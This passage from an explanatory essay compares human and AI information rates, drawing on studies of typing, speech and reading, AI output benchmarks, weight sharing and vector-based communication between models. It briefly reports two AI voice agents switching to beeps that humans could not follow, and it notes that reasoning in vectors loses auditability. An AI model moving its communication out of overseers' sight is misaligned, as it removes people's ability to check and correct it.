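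These findings fit poorly with the missing-limb comparison, since losing a limb rarely improves someone's mood and concentration. But Castelo and colleagues did not measure how well participants managed the tasks they normally use mobile internet for. If someone slept better but got lost on the way to a friend's house, the trial would have recorded only the better sleep.

### Facts that a computer will keep

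In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments on one of those uses, looking things up. According to *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions*, they found that people who expected to have access to information later remembered less of it but were better at remembering where to find it. *Smartphones and Cognition* describes one of the experiments, in which participants typed newly learned facts into a computer.

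This is a clear case of offloading, but it doesn't show that anyone's memory has become worse. Someone who keeps their passport in a drawer needs to remember which drawer but has little reason to memorise the passport number, though they could if they had to. People also rely on each other to remember things, which psychologists call *transactive memory*. One partner remembers the children's medical appointments and the other remembers when the car insurance is due. A search engine can take over some of that role, but this doesn't make it any more a part of its user than a spouse is.

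Sparrow, Liu and Wegner also reported that hard questions make people think of computers. They used a version of the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word while ignoring its meaning. People name the colour more slowly when the word is already on their minds, because it is harder to ignore. If people are slower with computer-related words after failing to answer a question, that suggests they were thinking of looking up the answer.

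Researchers have had trouble reproducing this part. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions* reports a replication that did not find convincing support for the effect, although the original article had been cited about 1,300 times by October 2020. The failure matters for premise 1 because the original experiment came closest to showing that people turn to the internet as automatically as to their own memory. It does not affect the separate finding that people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up.

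### Writing with a chatbot

A person who looks up a fact still has to decide what to do with it, but a chatbot can write the whole essay. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help, and recorded the electrical activity in their brains through sensors on the scalp. According to *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called the reduced mental engagement "cognitive debt".

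Weaker connections during the task are unsurprising and are not evidence of harm. Someone who takes the lift uses their leg muscles less than someone who takes the stairs, but their legs are no weaker when they arrive. To find out whether chatbots weaken people's abilities, researchers need to test people after taking the chatbot away.

In a final session, Kosmyna and colleagues had the ChatGPT users write without it, and they were still less engaged. But only 18 people took part in that session, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), and some of them were switching from unaided writing to ChatGPT. The people who had been writing unaided had also had three earlier sessions of practice. Since the ChatGPT users did not write an unaided essay at the start, the results can't show whether they lost an ability or only missed that practice. In *Comment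 on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative interpretation of the results.

The term "debt" also suggests that the harm grows over time. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes a survey of 299 science and engineering students by Choudhuri and colleagues, who propose a cycle in which delegating work weakens students' ability to do it alone, which makes them delegate more. This is plausible, but a survey can't easily show whether the delegating or the difficulty came first, because students who already find the work difficult have more reason to delegate it.

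*PAUSE* describes a much larger analysis from 2026, which covers 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. Supervision makes it harder to use a chatbot, so these tests come closer to measuring what the students could do alone. But the researchers did not decide who used AI, and students in different years may differ for other reasons. The scores also don't show that students lost skills they once had, since some probably never learned the material.

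### Falling below the starting level

Separating these possibilities requires measuring a person's ability before they have a device, while they use it and after they give it up. Suppose a driver finds six out of ten addresses in an unfamiliar city without help, then all ten with satellite navigation. If the driver finds six again after giving it up, the device helped while in use and did no lasting harm. Finding eight would suggest that the driver learned something about the city from using it, and finding four would suggest that the driver's own skill had declined.

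Musk's missing-limb remark compares only the second and third measurements. People will usually do worse without a useful device, whether it is a phone or a hammer. A fall from six addresses to four would matter more, because it would mean the device had replaced some of the driver's own ability. None of these experiments includes all three measurements. Castelo's participants, for example, had owned smartphones before the trial, so their first scores can't show what they were like without one.

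Even a fall to four would not make the device part of the driver. An arm gets weaker in a plaster cast, but the cast doesn't become part of the arm. Someone whose spouse managed the money for 30 years may handle it worse after the spouse dies than they did before the marriage. The test can also miss things that are part of a person. Removing a patient's appendix, for example, doesn't have to make the patient worse at anything.

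Experiments could help more directly if people first agreed on what makes something part of a mind. Under Clark and Chalmers's conditions, for instance, researchers could measure how often people consult their phones and how often they check the answers their phones give. But Rupert could still call the phone a tool, whatever the researchers found.

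## Measurements of how fast people take in and give out information

Researchers can test premise 2, that people put information out slowly, without settling whether a phone is part of its user. They have timed people typing, talking and reading for decades. Their estimates range from a few to about 60 bits per second, and much of the spread comes from differences in what they count.

### Calculating a rate

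An information rate is the number of choices a person makes per second multiplied by the number of bits in each choice. In the game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A well-chosen question yields one bit, so 20 of them can identify one thing among about a million (2²⁰). The first player takes a few seconds to think of the thing, and *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) concludes that this kind of thinking runs at 10 bits per second or less.

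Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, apply the same method to typing. An advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is 10 characters a second.

The number of bits each character carries is harder to determine because it depends on how predictable the text is. Most readers who see "the cat sat on the m" can guess the next letter, so that letter carries very little information. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry about 4.8 bits, and the typist would produce 48 bits per second. English is much more predictable than that, so the actual rate is lower.

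Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, measured this predictability in 1951 by having people guess the next character of a text from the ones before it. The better they guessed, the less information the character added. He arrived at about one bit per character, which means that roughly 80 percent of printed English is redundant, as Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, explain. The typist's rate is therefore:

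2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Shannon's guessing game can also be run with a language model. The model gives every possible next token a probability, which determines how many bits the actual next token carries. Zhong and colleagues did this for 925 stories from Reddit and got about 3.7 bits per token, or roughly one bit per character. This figure is not fixed for English, because the result varies with the kind of text and the amount of context the model is given. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that the result fell within Shannon's range with 100 characters of context and was still declining slowly at around 10,000. It was also higher for poetry than for web pages.

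The method doesn't count how hard the typist strikes a key or whether the keystroke lasts 91 milliseconds or 92, because neither changes the text. Discounting predictable letters also fits the way people type, since expert typists slow down sharply when they copy random characters.

Few people type 120 words a minute. A 2018 study of 136 million keystrokes by 168,000 volunteers found an average of 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024). That is about four bits per second. Someone typing 35 words a minute with two thumbs on a phone sends about three.

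### The survey behind "10 bits per second"

Zheng and Meister argue that the typist's rate reflects a limit on people in general, not just on how fast fingers can move. They used existing data rather than running new experiments. According to Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, they searched studies, popular science articles and Guinness World Records for activities whose speed they could convert into bits.

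Some of their cases, such as blindfolded speedcubing, separate looking from moving. A competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In 2023 Tommy Cherry set a record after studying his cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. He then solved it in just over seven seconds. If his hands had been the main limit, solving should have taken much longer than studying.

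Memory contests give similar results. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 226 bits, or about 18 per second. The record holder for binary digits studied them for five minutes and recalled 1,467, or about five bits per second.

Zheng and Meister also looked at video games and laboratory tests. Professional players of the strategy game StarCraft reach 1,000 actions a minute in intense battles, though many of the actions repeat the same order. At one bit per action, that is about 17 bits per second. In experiments from the 1950s, people pressed a key to show which of several lamps had lit up. With more lamps, each key press conveyed more information but took longer, so the rate stayed at about five bits per second.

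Zheng and Meister's calculation for Tetris appears to be wrong. They put the best players at about seven bits per second, but they also say that these players place three to four pieces a second and have up to 36 ways to place each one, which works out at 16 to 21 bits per second. The discrepancy barely affects their argument, because they present the numbers as rough estimates and are trying to explain a far larger gap. "10 bits per second" is shorthand for a range from about 5 to 20, with a few tasks higher still. Many of the figures come from champions and professionals, so most people would score lower.

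Other researchers have asked narrower questions and reached different limits. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated that cognitive control, the ability to select and prioritise what reaches the conscious mind, has a capacity of three to four bits per second. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, found that when the hand continuously follows what the eye sees, people's information rate rises as the task gets harder, so there may be no fixed limit.

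### Why speech can run at 13 or 39 bits per second

The best-known estimate for speech, an average of 39 bits per second, is about four times Zheng and Meister's figure. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 people reading short texts aloud in 17 languages. They counted the syllables per second and used large collections of writing to estimate the information in each syllable, which ranged from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains that five bits amount to a choice among 32 syllables and eight bits to a choice among 256. People tend to speak faster in languages with less information per syllable, so the languages have similar information rates.

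In *From "um" to "yeah"*, Bergey and DeDeo (2024) found a third of that rate for spontaneous English conversation. They used a language model to calculate how surprising each word was, given roughly the last half-minute of talk. The average was 4.04 bits per word, or 13.2 bits per second. More than a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit each.

The two teams differ mainly in how much they assume the listener already knows. Coupé and colleagues took account of only the previous syllable in the same word, so they treated each word as if nothing had been said before it. Bergey and DeDeo assumed that the listener had been following the conversation. The word "protein" would be surprising out of the blue, but not while a friend was explaining why people should eat more fish. Coupé and colleagues acknowledge that a longer context would refine their estimate. They also cut out pauses longer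 than 150 milliseconds and let the speakers rehearse, which suits a comparison of languages but makes the speech more fluent than ordinary talk.

For someone dictating to a chatbot, 13 bits per second is the better estimate, because the chatbot can use the earlier conversation as context.

Estimates for reading also vary, in this case because they start from different measures of reading speed. Zheng and Meister use eye movements. The eye rests on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters. At one bit per letter, that gives 28 to 45 bits per second, which is fast for everyday reading. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, or about 20 bits per second. Speed readers can skim 700 words a minute, about 60 letters per second, but they understand less.

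| Activity | Bits per second | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, average volunteer | About 4 | Characters, at one bit each | Speed from The New York Times |
| Typing, expert | 10 | Characters, at one bit each | Zheng and Meister |
| Conversation in English | 13 | Words, given the last half-minute of talk | Bergey and DeDeo |
| Reading silently, average | About 20 | Characters, at one bit each | Speed from Xie and Alanwar |
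| Reading silently, from eye movements | 28 to 45 | Letters the eye covers, at one bit each | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading aloud in 17 languages | 39 | Syllables, with almost no context | Coupé and colleagues |
| Skimming | Under 60 | Letters the eye covers, with poorer understanding | Zheng and Meister |

These figures are consistent because the amount of information a listener gets from speech depends on what that listener could already have guessed. A second of speech can carry 39 bits for a listener who knows only which syllables are common, but 13 for one who knows what the conversation is about.

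### Musk's daily average

Musk said that people average less than one bit per second over a whole day. He counted tokens as bits, but measurements of how much people talk give a similar figure.

Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025), in *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?*, pooled data on 2,197 people in four countries who had worn small audio recorders. The devices switched on for short periods through the day, and researchers transcribed the clips and scaled up the word counts. Men averaged 11,950 words a day and women 13,349. The overall average was about 12,700, as Matthias Mehl, the psychologist who led the research, says in an interview by Rajalakshmi (2026), in *Are we talking less?*

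At one bit per character, a five-letter word and the space after it carry about six bits. At that rate, 12,700 words a day carry about 76,000 bits, which averages 0.9 bits per second over the full 24 hours. Bergey and DeDeo's figure of four bits per word would lower this average to 0.6. Coupé and colleagues' rate of 39 bits per second while speaking would raise it to about 1.8, if people talk at the pace Bergey and DeDeo recorded.

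These figures leave out typing. At six bits a word, another 1,700 typed words a day would raise the average to one bit per second. Mehl's earlier study, published in 2007, found a higher average of about 15,900 spoken words a day, and he says people may have made up the difference with text messages and social media. Either way, Musk's figure is about right for an ordinary person.

This low average reveals very little about how fast people *can* communicate, though. At the pace of the conversations Bergey and DeDeo studied, a person would speak 12,700 words in about 65 minutes and be silent for the other 15 or so waking hours. Tidwell and colleagues estimate that the most talkative person in their data spoke more than 120,000 words a day, which at six bits a word is about eight bits per second averaged over 24 hours. Most people could tell their computers far more than they do now by talking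 for longer. The low average mostly reflects how much they have to say, and to whom, so it is weak evidence that a slow link is holding them back.

### A billion bits in, ten bits out

Zheng and Meister were less interested in computers than in why the brain takes in so much more information than people act on. They calculate that a single cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the roughly six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. That is roughly 100 million times the rate at which people act on information. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister says the brain sifts through a billion bits every second to pick out the ten it will use.

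The ratio compares a capacity with an information rate, as Musk's figures for computers and people do. The billion bits include every change in light that the cones could register, while the ten bits include only what matters to a task. The gap is also smaller at the optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain. Zheng and Meister put the nerve's capacity at 100 million bits per second or less. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of about 10 million, which researchers scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. Even by that lower estimate, the nerve can carry about a million times as much information as people act on.

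Zheng and Meister consider several explanations for the slowness:

- *Unreliable nerve cells.* If single cells were noisy, the brain might need large numbers of them to do simple things. But even at the low firing rates typical of the cortex, one cell can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person.
- *One thing at a time.* The senses process many signals in parallel, whereas deliberate thought seems to proceed in single file. A guest at a party can follow only one conversation, and chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister think this accounts for much of the gap, but it raises the question of why thought is serial.
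- *Evolution.* The first brains may have steered animals towards food and away from predators. An animal is in only one place and can go in only one direction, so it had no use for planning several routes at once. Human thought may have inherited this design.
- *A scarce resource.* Psychologists often say that tasks compete for some limited resource in the brain, but Zheng and Meister found no convincing account of what it is. A realistic simulation of simple decisions needed only 2,000 nerve cells, and the front part of the human cortex has about a billion.

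Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain needs those cells to switch between tasks, though they call this idea very speculative. A driver, for example, glances from the road to the mirror to the speedometer, and each glance requires a different ten bits of information.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, discusses another possibility, raised by the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, that the body set the brain's pace. Mammals' brains vary in volume by a factor of several thousand, but their electrical rhythms run at similar speeds, and their muscles also work in much the same way. If so, planning much faster than muscles could act would have brought little evolutionary advantage.

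Which explanation is correct matters for premise 5. A device that bypasses the hands and mouth could remove the limit if they cause it, but would leave most of it in place if the cause is how fast people can form one thought after another.

### What the figure may leave out

*Movement.* Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the survey omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculated a rate of about 465 bits per second for 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, recorded ten times a second. This calculation assumes that every combination of positions is equally likely, much as the figure of 4.8 bits per letter assumes that every letter is. Real joint positions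 are more predictable. For example, someone whose left leg is swinging forward almost certainly has their right foot on the ground.

Zheng and Meister deliberately leave out such details because they count only differences that affect the task. Jiang defends this choice with the example of someone solving a Rubik's cube. The person decides which face to turn, and practised movements, touch and the cube's mechanism do the rest. This seems right for typing and talking, but it depends on the task. If someone were teaching a robot to fold a shirt by demonstration, the exact movements of their hands would be part of the message. Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks and calls the argument for it "pretty airtight".

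*Unspoken thought.* Many people feel that they think far more than they can put into words. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". At ten bits per second, a person could have any one of about 1,000 thoughts in the next second. Zheng and Meister suggest that people mistake being able to have any of these thoughts for having all of them at once. They compare this to the false impression that everything in view is sharp. Someone who stares at one letter on this page can read only a few letters on either side of it.

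"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" also argues that claims of photographic memory don't imply a fast intake of information. One artist paints detailed cityscapes after a helicopter flight. Even if he remembered 1,000 buildings perfectly and each was in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in about 10 bits per building, or 10,000 bits in total. Over a 45-minute flight, that is about four bits per second.

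Meister told Neith that people could in principle also absorb a great deal without being aware of it, but that he has not seen any evidence that they do. He cited, for example, an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted, but learning that most lines are roughly vertical takes only about two bits.

These replies make a hidden, much faster stream of thought less plausible, but they don't rule it out. Jiang points out that the existing estimates are all based on physical behaviour, and considers it an open question whether such a stream exists. The memory contests show that slow hands are not the only limit, but they test only what competitors can report afterwards, so they would miss any thought that left no memory.

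*Shared context.* A few words can convey a great deal to someone who already knows the background. Expectant grandparents who get the message "It's a girl" learn only about one bit, since they already knew about the pregnancy and were waiting to hear the baby's sex, but the message may change their plans for the next 20 years. Musk made a similar point on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he compared memes to data compression because they call up a set of ideas that the other person already has.

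This doesn't make the 10-bit figure too low, because an information rate is supposed to leave out what the receiver already knows. Bergey and DeDeo's estimate for speech is lower than Coupé and colleagues' because it allows for more context. The objection is to using bits to measure how much people achieve by communicating, since two longtime colleagues may exchange fewer bits than two strangers and get more done.

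### Taking in faster than giving out

Musk says the link between people and computers is worst on the output side, and for text, ordinary reading and typing speeds support him. People read non-fiction at 238 words a minute and type at 51, so they can read a computer's text almost five times as fast as they can type a reply. Speaking narrows the gap considerably, since the conversations Bergey and DeDeo analysed ran at nearly 200 words a minute, but listeners can speed up a recording. Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he plays recordings at double speed when he is paying attention, though he can't as easily talk twice as fast.

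People take in pictures quickly too. In one experiment that Zheng and Meister describe, participants saw 16 line drawings for half a second, and most could name two of them. If each name is a choice among 1,000 common objects, that is 20 bits in half a second, or 40 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister nevertheless conclude that perception and action run at similar rates. Their view fits the memory contests, in which people had to retain everything they took in. Reading doesn't require full retention, and someone who reads a page at 20 bits per second usually remembers the gist but forgets most of the wording. The reading figures therefore measure how much text a person takes in rather than how much they retain.

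On these figures, an average typist takes in information about five times as fast as they give it out, and the ratio is smaller for someone who talks. In practice, exchanges with a chatbot can be far more lopsided. A person might spend two minutes reading a 500-word answer, which carries about 3,000 bits, and then reply "yes", in which case faster typing would save them about a second.

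## Measurements of how fast AI systems communicate and decide

Musk's figure of a trillion bits per second is realistic for the connections between computer chips, but no AI system writes or makes decisions at that rate. When the task is writing English, leading AI systems in late 2026 were roughly 20 to 50 times as fast as an expert typist. Premise 3 says that AI systems communicate and decide many orders of magnitude faster than people, and whether that is true depends on which of four kinds of speed it refers to:

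- *Link capacity* is the most bits per second that a connection between machines can carry.
- *Output rate* is the information that a system puts out per second.
- *Reaction time* is the latency between a request and the start of the response.
- *Time to finish* is how long a whole task takes.

A system can deliver a lot of data per second and still take a long time to deliver the first of it. A lorry full of hard drives, for example, can deliver more data per second than most internet connections, but none of the data arrives until the end of the trip.

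### Link capacity

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, introduced in 2024 for AI data centres, exchange up to 1.8 terabytes (about 14 trillion bits) per second with neighbouring chips. Musk's figure is, if anything, too low for such a link.

Chips need such fast links because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and after each layer its chips must pool 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each. They would exchange 16 million bits to produce one token, which would give a reader about four bits of information. Nearly all the traffic is intermediate results that never leave the system.

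The human equivalent of traffic over the chip's links is traffic inside the brain, not speech. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the brain's two halves. If each can carry 10 bits per second, Zheng and Meister's estimate for a typical cell in the cortex, together they can carry about two billion bits per second. By this rough estimate, the chip's links have about 7,000 times the capacity of the brain's, whereas Musk compared a trillion bits per second with 10, a ratio of 100 billion.

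### Output rate

A fair comparison with a typist uses the text that a model writes. A model that writes 100 tokens per second produces about 400 characters per second. Zheng and Meister's measure, which gives an expert typist 10 bits per second, gives this model about 400 bits per second, or about 40 times the typist's rate.

Measured speeds for leading models are both above and below that. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of results from a firm that tests AI models, lists 45 to 49 tokens per second for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since replaced. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 55 to 69 for a model that Anthropic released the same month. Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic* lists 95 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 134 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, two other Anthropic models.

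These models write one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. Zheng and Meister describe human thought as similarly sequential. Engineers have sped up the models' writing in two ways. One is to run an ordinary model on specialized chips. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times its standard speed. Digital Today reports 981 tokens per second for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, also on Cerebras chips. The other way is to build a model that writes many tokens in parallel. *Mercury* (2025) describes a coding model of this type that reached 1,109 tokens per second on ordinary Nvidia chips.

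The highest speed here is 1,521 tokens per second, which Artificial Analysis listed for Celeris-1, a model released in July 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Celeris-1* later listed 720. A change in method could explain the drop. The firm used to count only the time while text was arriving, but Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* now includes the wait beforehand. Celeris-1 would take about 0.73 seconds to start a 1,000-token answer and 0.66 seconds to write it, which works out at 720 tokens per second.

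| System | Tokens per second | Bits per second, at four per token | Multiple of an expert typist | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45 to 49 | 180 to 200 | About 20 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55 to 69 | 220 to 280 | 22 to 28 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95 | 380 | 38 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 134 | 540 | 54 | Artificial Analysis |
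| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | 3,000 | 300 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 3,900 | 390 | Digital Today |
| Mercury Coder Mini | 1,109 | 4,400 | 440 | *Mercury* |
| Celeris-1, while writing | 1,521 | 6,100 | 610 | Artificial Analysis |

An average typist produces about four bits per second, so the multiples would be two and a half times as large for most people. They would be slightly smaller for someone speaking at 13 bits per second.

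The table also overstates what a user receives, because many of these tokens are intermediate steps, often long, that reasoning models write before the answer. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort took 573 seconds to begin its answer and another five to write 500 tokens. That is 2,000 bits in 578 seconds, or about 3.5 bits per second, slightly slower than an average typist. Claude Fable 5.1 took 198 seconds in all, or about 10 bits per second, the same as an expert typist.

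These rates would be higher for longer answers, and a person would also need time to think about a hard question. But someone who waits ten minutes for three paragraphs has little trouble keeping up with the text.

### Reaction time and time to finish

Musk said in Shanghai that a millisecond is an eternity to a computer. A chip that completes three billion steps per second does complete three million in a millisecond. But a language model needs an enormous number of steps for each token. One that writes 50 tokens per second takes 20 milliseconds per token, so in one millisecond it does about a twentieth of the work for a single token.

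Language models usually take seconds to begin a reply. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra began its answers after about three seconds at its lowest effort setting and 200 seconds at its highest. The fastest model in the firm's comparison, a small model called Tiny Aya Global, took 0.19 seconds. That is about as long as the usual gap between speakers in a conversation, so most language models are slower to reply than people are when talking. Simpler automated systems, such as trading programs, can react in millionths of a second.

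Reaction time is also a poor guide to how soon a model will finish a task. Artificial Analysis' *Google* includes two models that scored almost the same on the firm's index, a set of tests covering office work, coding and science. Gemini 4 Carbon, at low effort, began answering after 6.6 seconds, and Gemini 4 Neon, at medium effort, after 21.9 seconds. Yet Carbon took 26.2 minutes per task, while Neon took only 9.1.

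The most capable systems can take even longer. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in November 2026 and took 41.5 minutes per task at maximum effort. The firm calculates these times from the number of tokens a model writes and how fast it writes them, so they would leave out time spent waiting for other software. On a separate test of computer use, OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A person might need a few minutes for some tasks that take an AI this long and several days for others, so the times alone don't show whether people or AI systems are faster.

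An AI model's speed depends heavily on the hardware that runs it. Digital Today reported that Kimi K2.6, given a 10,000-token prompt, finished a 500-token answer in 5.6 seconds on Cerebras chips and in 163.7 seconds on its developer's service. The developer's service delivered about 12 bits per second, close to the rate of conversation.

OpenAI's announcement of its faster service suggests that people often wait for AI, rather than the other way round. OpenAI says it wants to learn how products change "when the model can keep pace with the person using it". Its researchers often start a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, and the company expects the extra speed to allow several rounds in one working day.

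### Reading, working hours and copies

The gap is much wider for reading than for writing. A model has to write its tokens in order, but it can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, since they already exist. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Celeris-1 began answering 10,000-token prompts after 0.56 seconds. An average reader would need 32 minutes to read that much text, about 7,500 words. By that measure, the model reads more than 3,000 times as fast as a person.

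A model can also run around the clock, so a typist who works eight hours a day falls behind by another factor of three. More importantly, a company can run many copies at once. At about 250 bits per second each, 1,000 copies of Claude Fable 5.1 running continuously would write about 75,000 times as much as one expert typist with a full-time job. Reaching a trillion bits per second would take about four billion copies.

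Whether to add the copies' speeds together depends on what the copies are doing. If 1,000 copies are answering 1,000 customers, each customer still has only one copy to keep up with. If the copies are all working on one research project, a person who wants to follow it has 1,000 streams of text to read.

### Copies that share what they learn

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks, has argued since 2023 that digital systems have a deeper advantage in communication. A neural network stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Two copies of a model that start with the same weights can train on different material, such as medical papers for one and legal papers for the other. Training produces a set of weight changes for each copy, and both copies then apply the average of those changes, so each also learns from the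 papers the other trained on. Hinton compares this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections. A surgeon's brain might contain the right settings for tying a knot, but those settings wouldn't work in a student's brain, so the surgeon has to explain and demonstrate, and the student has to practise.

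These numbers are closer to Musk's than any for written text. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits, which a Blackwell chip's links could carry in just over a second. This is again a capacity, and the useful content is smaller. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight, or about two trillion bits for a model of this size. Even that would take almost 5,000 years to pass on in conversation, at 13 bits per second without a break.

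Hinton's argument has two limits. First, only copies of the same model can share what they learn by averaging their weights. A different model has to learn from their output instead. Second, the copies that answer users' questions mostly run with fixed weights, so for now this sharing happens mainly during training. If one copy finds a better way to repair a boiler, the others can't use it until the company retrains the model or the copy writes the method down somewhere they can read it.

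### Passing vectors instead of words

AI systems could also communicate faster without using words. To choose each token, a language model first computes a *vector*, a list of thousands of numbers that represents the text so far. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000), and in ordinary text carries about four. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times the token's maximum.

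The useful gain is smaller than that. Engineers routinely round a model's numbers to eight bits or fewer with little effect on its answers, so many of the digits don't matter. And if the receiving model uses the vector only to choose a word, it gets at most 16.6 bits from the vector. A vector is more useful when it preserves information that a single word would lose, such as several possible next steps the model has not yet chosen between.

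Researchers have tried using a model's internal numbers in place of words, both within one model and between models. Within one model, the model takes its own vector as its next input instead of turning it into a word. Xie and Alanwar report that models that reason this way, or in images, have done better on several tasks than models that reason in words. Between models, one model gives another its stored internal numbers. Tianyu Fu and colleagues found in *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) that this was about twice as fast as passing text, and somewhat more accurate. The gain is useful but far from 4,000 times, partly because the second model still has to write its answer one token at a time.

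Such methods were still mostly experimental in late 2026. Leading products reason in tokens, and companies charge for them. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million tokens it writes, according to Artificial Analysis. Companies publish little about their models' inner workings, so some may use vectors more than outsiders know. One reason for caution is that people can read words but not vectors. Xie and Alanwar say that moving reasoning out of language means losing "auditability", the ability to check how a system reached its answer.

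In a demonstration from early 2025, two AI voice agents talked in English until each confirmed that the other was also an AI. They then switched to a series of beeps that encoded ordinary text and that no human listener could follow. The software that produced the beeps, ggwave, sends 8 to 16 bytes per second, which is 8 to 16 English characters. People talk at least that fast, so the switch did not speed up the agents' communication.

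### How much computing goes into each bit

So far the comparison has been about how much people and machines put out. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, compared that with how much they compute. He defined an *embodiment factor*:

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ communication rate

Lawrence assumed that a desktop computer performs 10 billion calculations per second and has a connection of one billion bits per second, so its ratio of computation to communication is 10. For a person, he assumed a billion billion (10¹⁸) calculations per second and about 100 bits per second, which gives a ratio of 10¹⁶. He compares the human mind to a Formula 1 engine in a car with bicycle wheels, because a person can share almost none of what they compute, while a computer can share a large part.

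He argues that people make up for this by using their computing power to decide what is worth saying and to predict what others already know. In one of his examples, someone comes home to find their partner sitting in silence because her mother is seriously ill, and goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears because she realises that they know. The sound of the kettle carries perhaps one bit, but each of them needs a detailed understanding of the other to make sense of it.

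If Lawrence is right, a low information rate doesn't show that little thought went into a message. His worry about machines differed from Musk's. He feared systems that aren't conscious but learn enough about people from their data to influence them without their noticing.

The factor of 10¹⁶ is very uncertain. Lawrence's figure for the brain is an estimate of what a full simulation would need, and he put a question mark beside it. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ calculations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities. Dividing that figure by Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second gives a human factor of 10¹⁴. Much of the brain's computing also goes into seeing and moving rather than into thoughts a person might communicate.

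The computer's factor of 10 has a more basic problem, which is that Lawrence, like Musk, used an information rate for people and a link capacity for the machine. A language model gives a fairer comparison. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs about two calculations per weight, or 200 billion per token. At four bits per token, that is 50 billion calculations per bit, or a factor of 5 × 10¹⁰. This is about 2,000 times lower than the revised human figure but five billion times Lawrence's figure for a computer, so a language model communicating in words also conveys very little of what it computes.

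## What happens where machines already work faster than people can follow

People already supervise machines that trade, write code and look for software flaws faster than anyone can follow. Some machines have acted before people could react, others have written more than people could read, and AI systems have produced bug reports faster than people can check them. In the best-documented cases, the speed at which people could give instructions was seldom the main problem.

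### Markets that move faster than traders can react

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points. It recovered quickly but ended the day 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, investigated the event, now known as the Flash Crash, and released their findings that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists the main ones.

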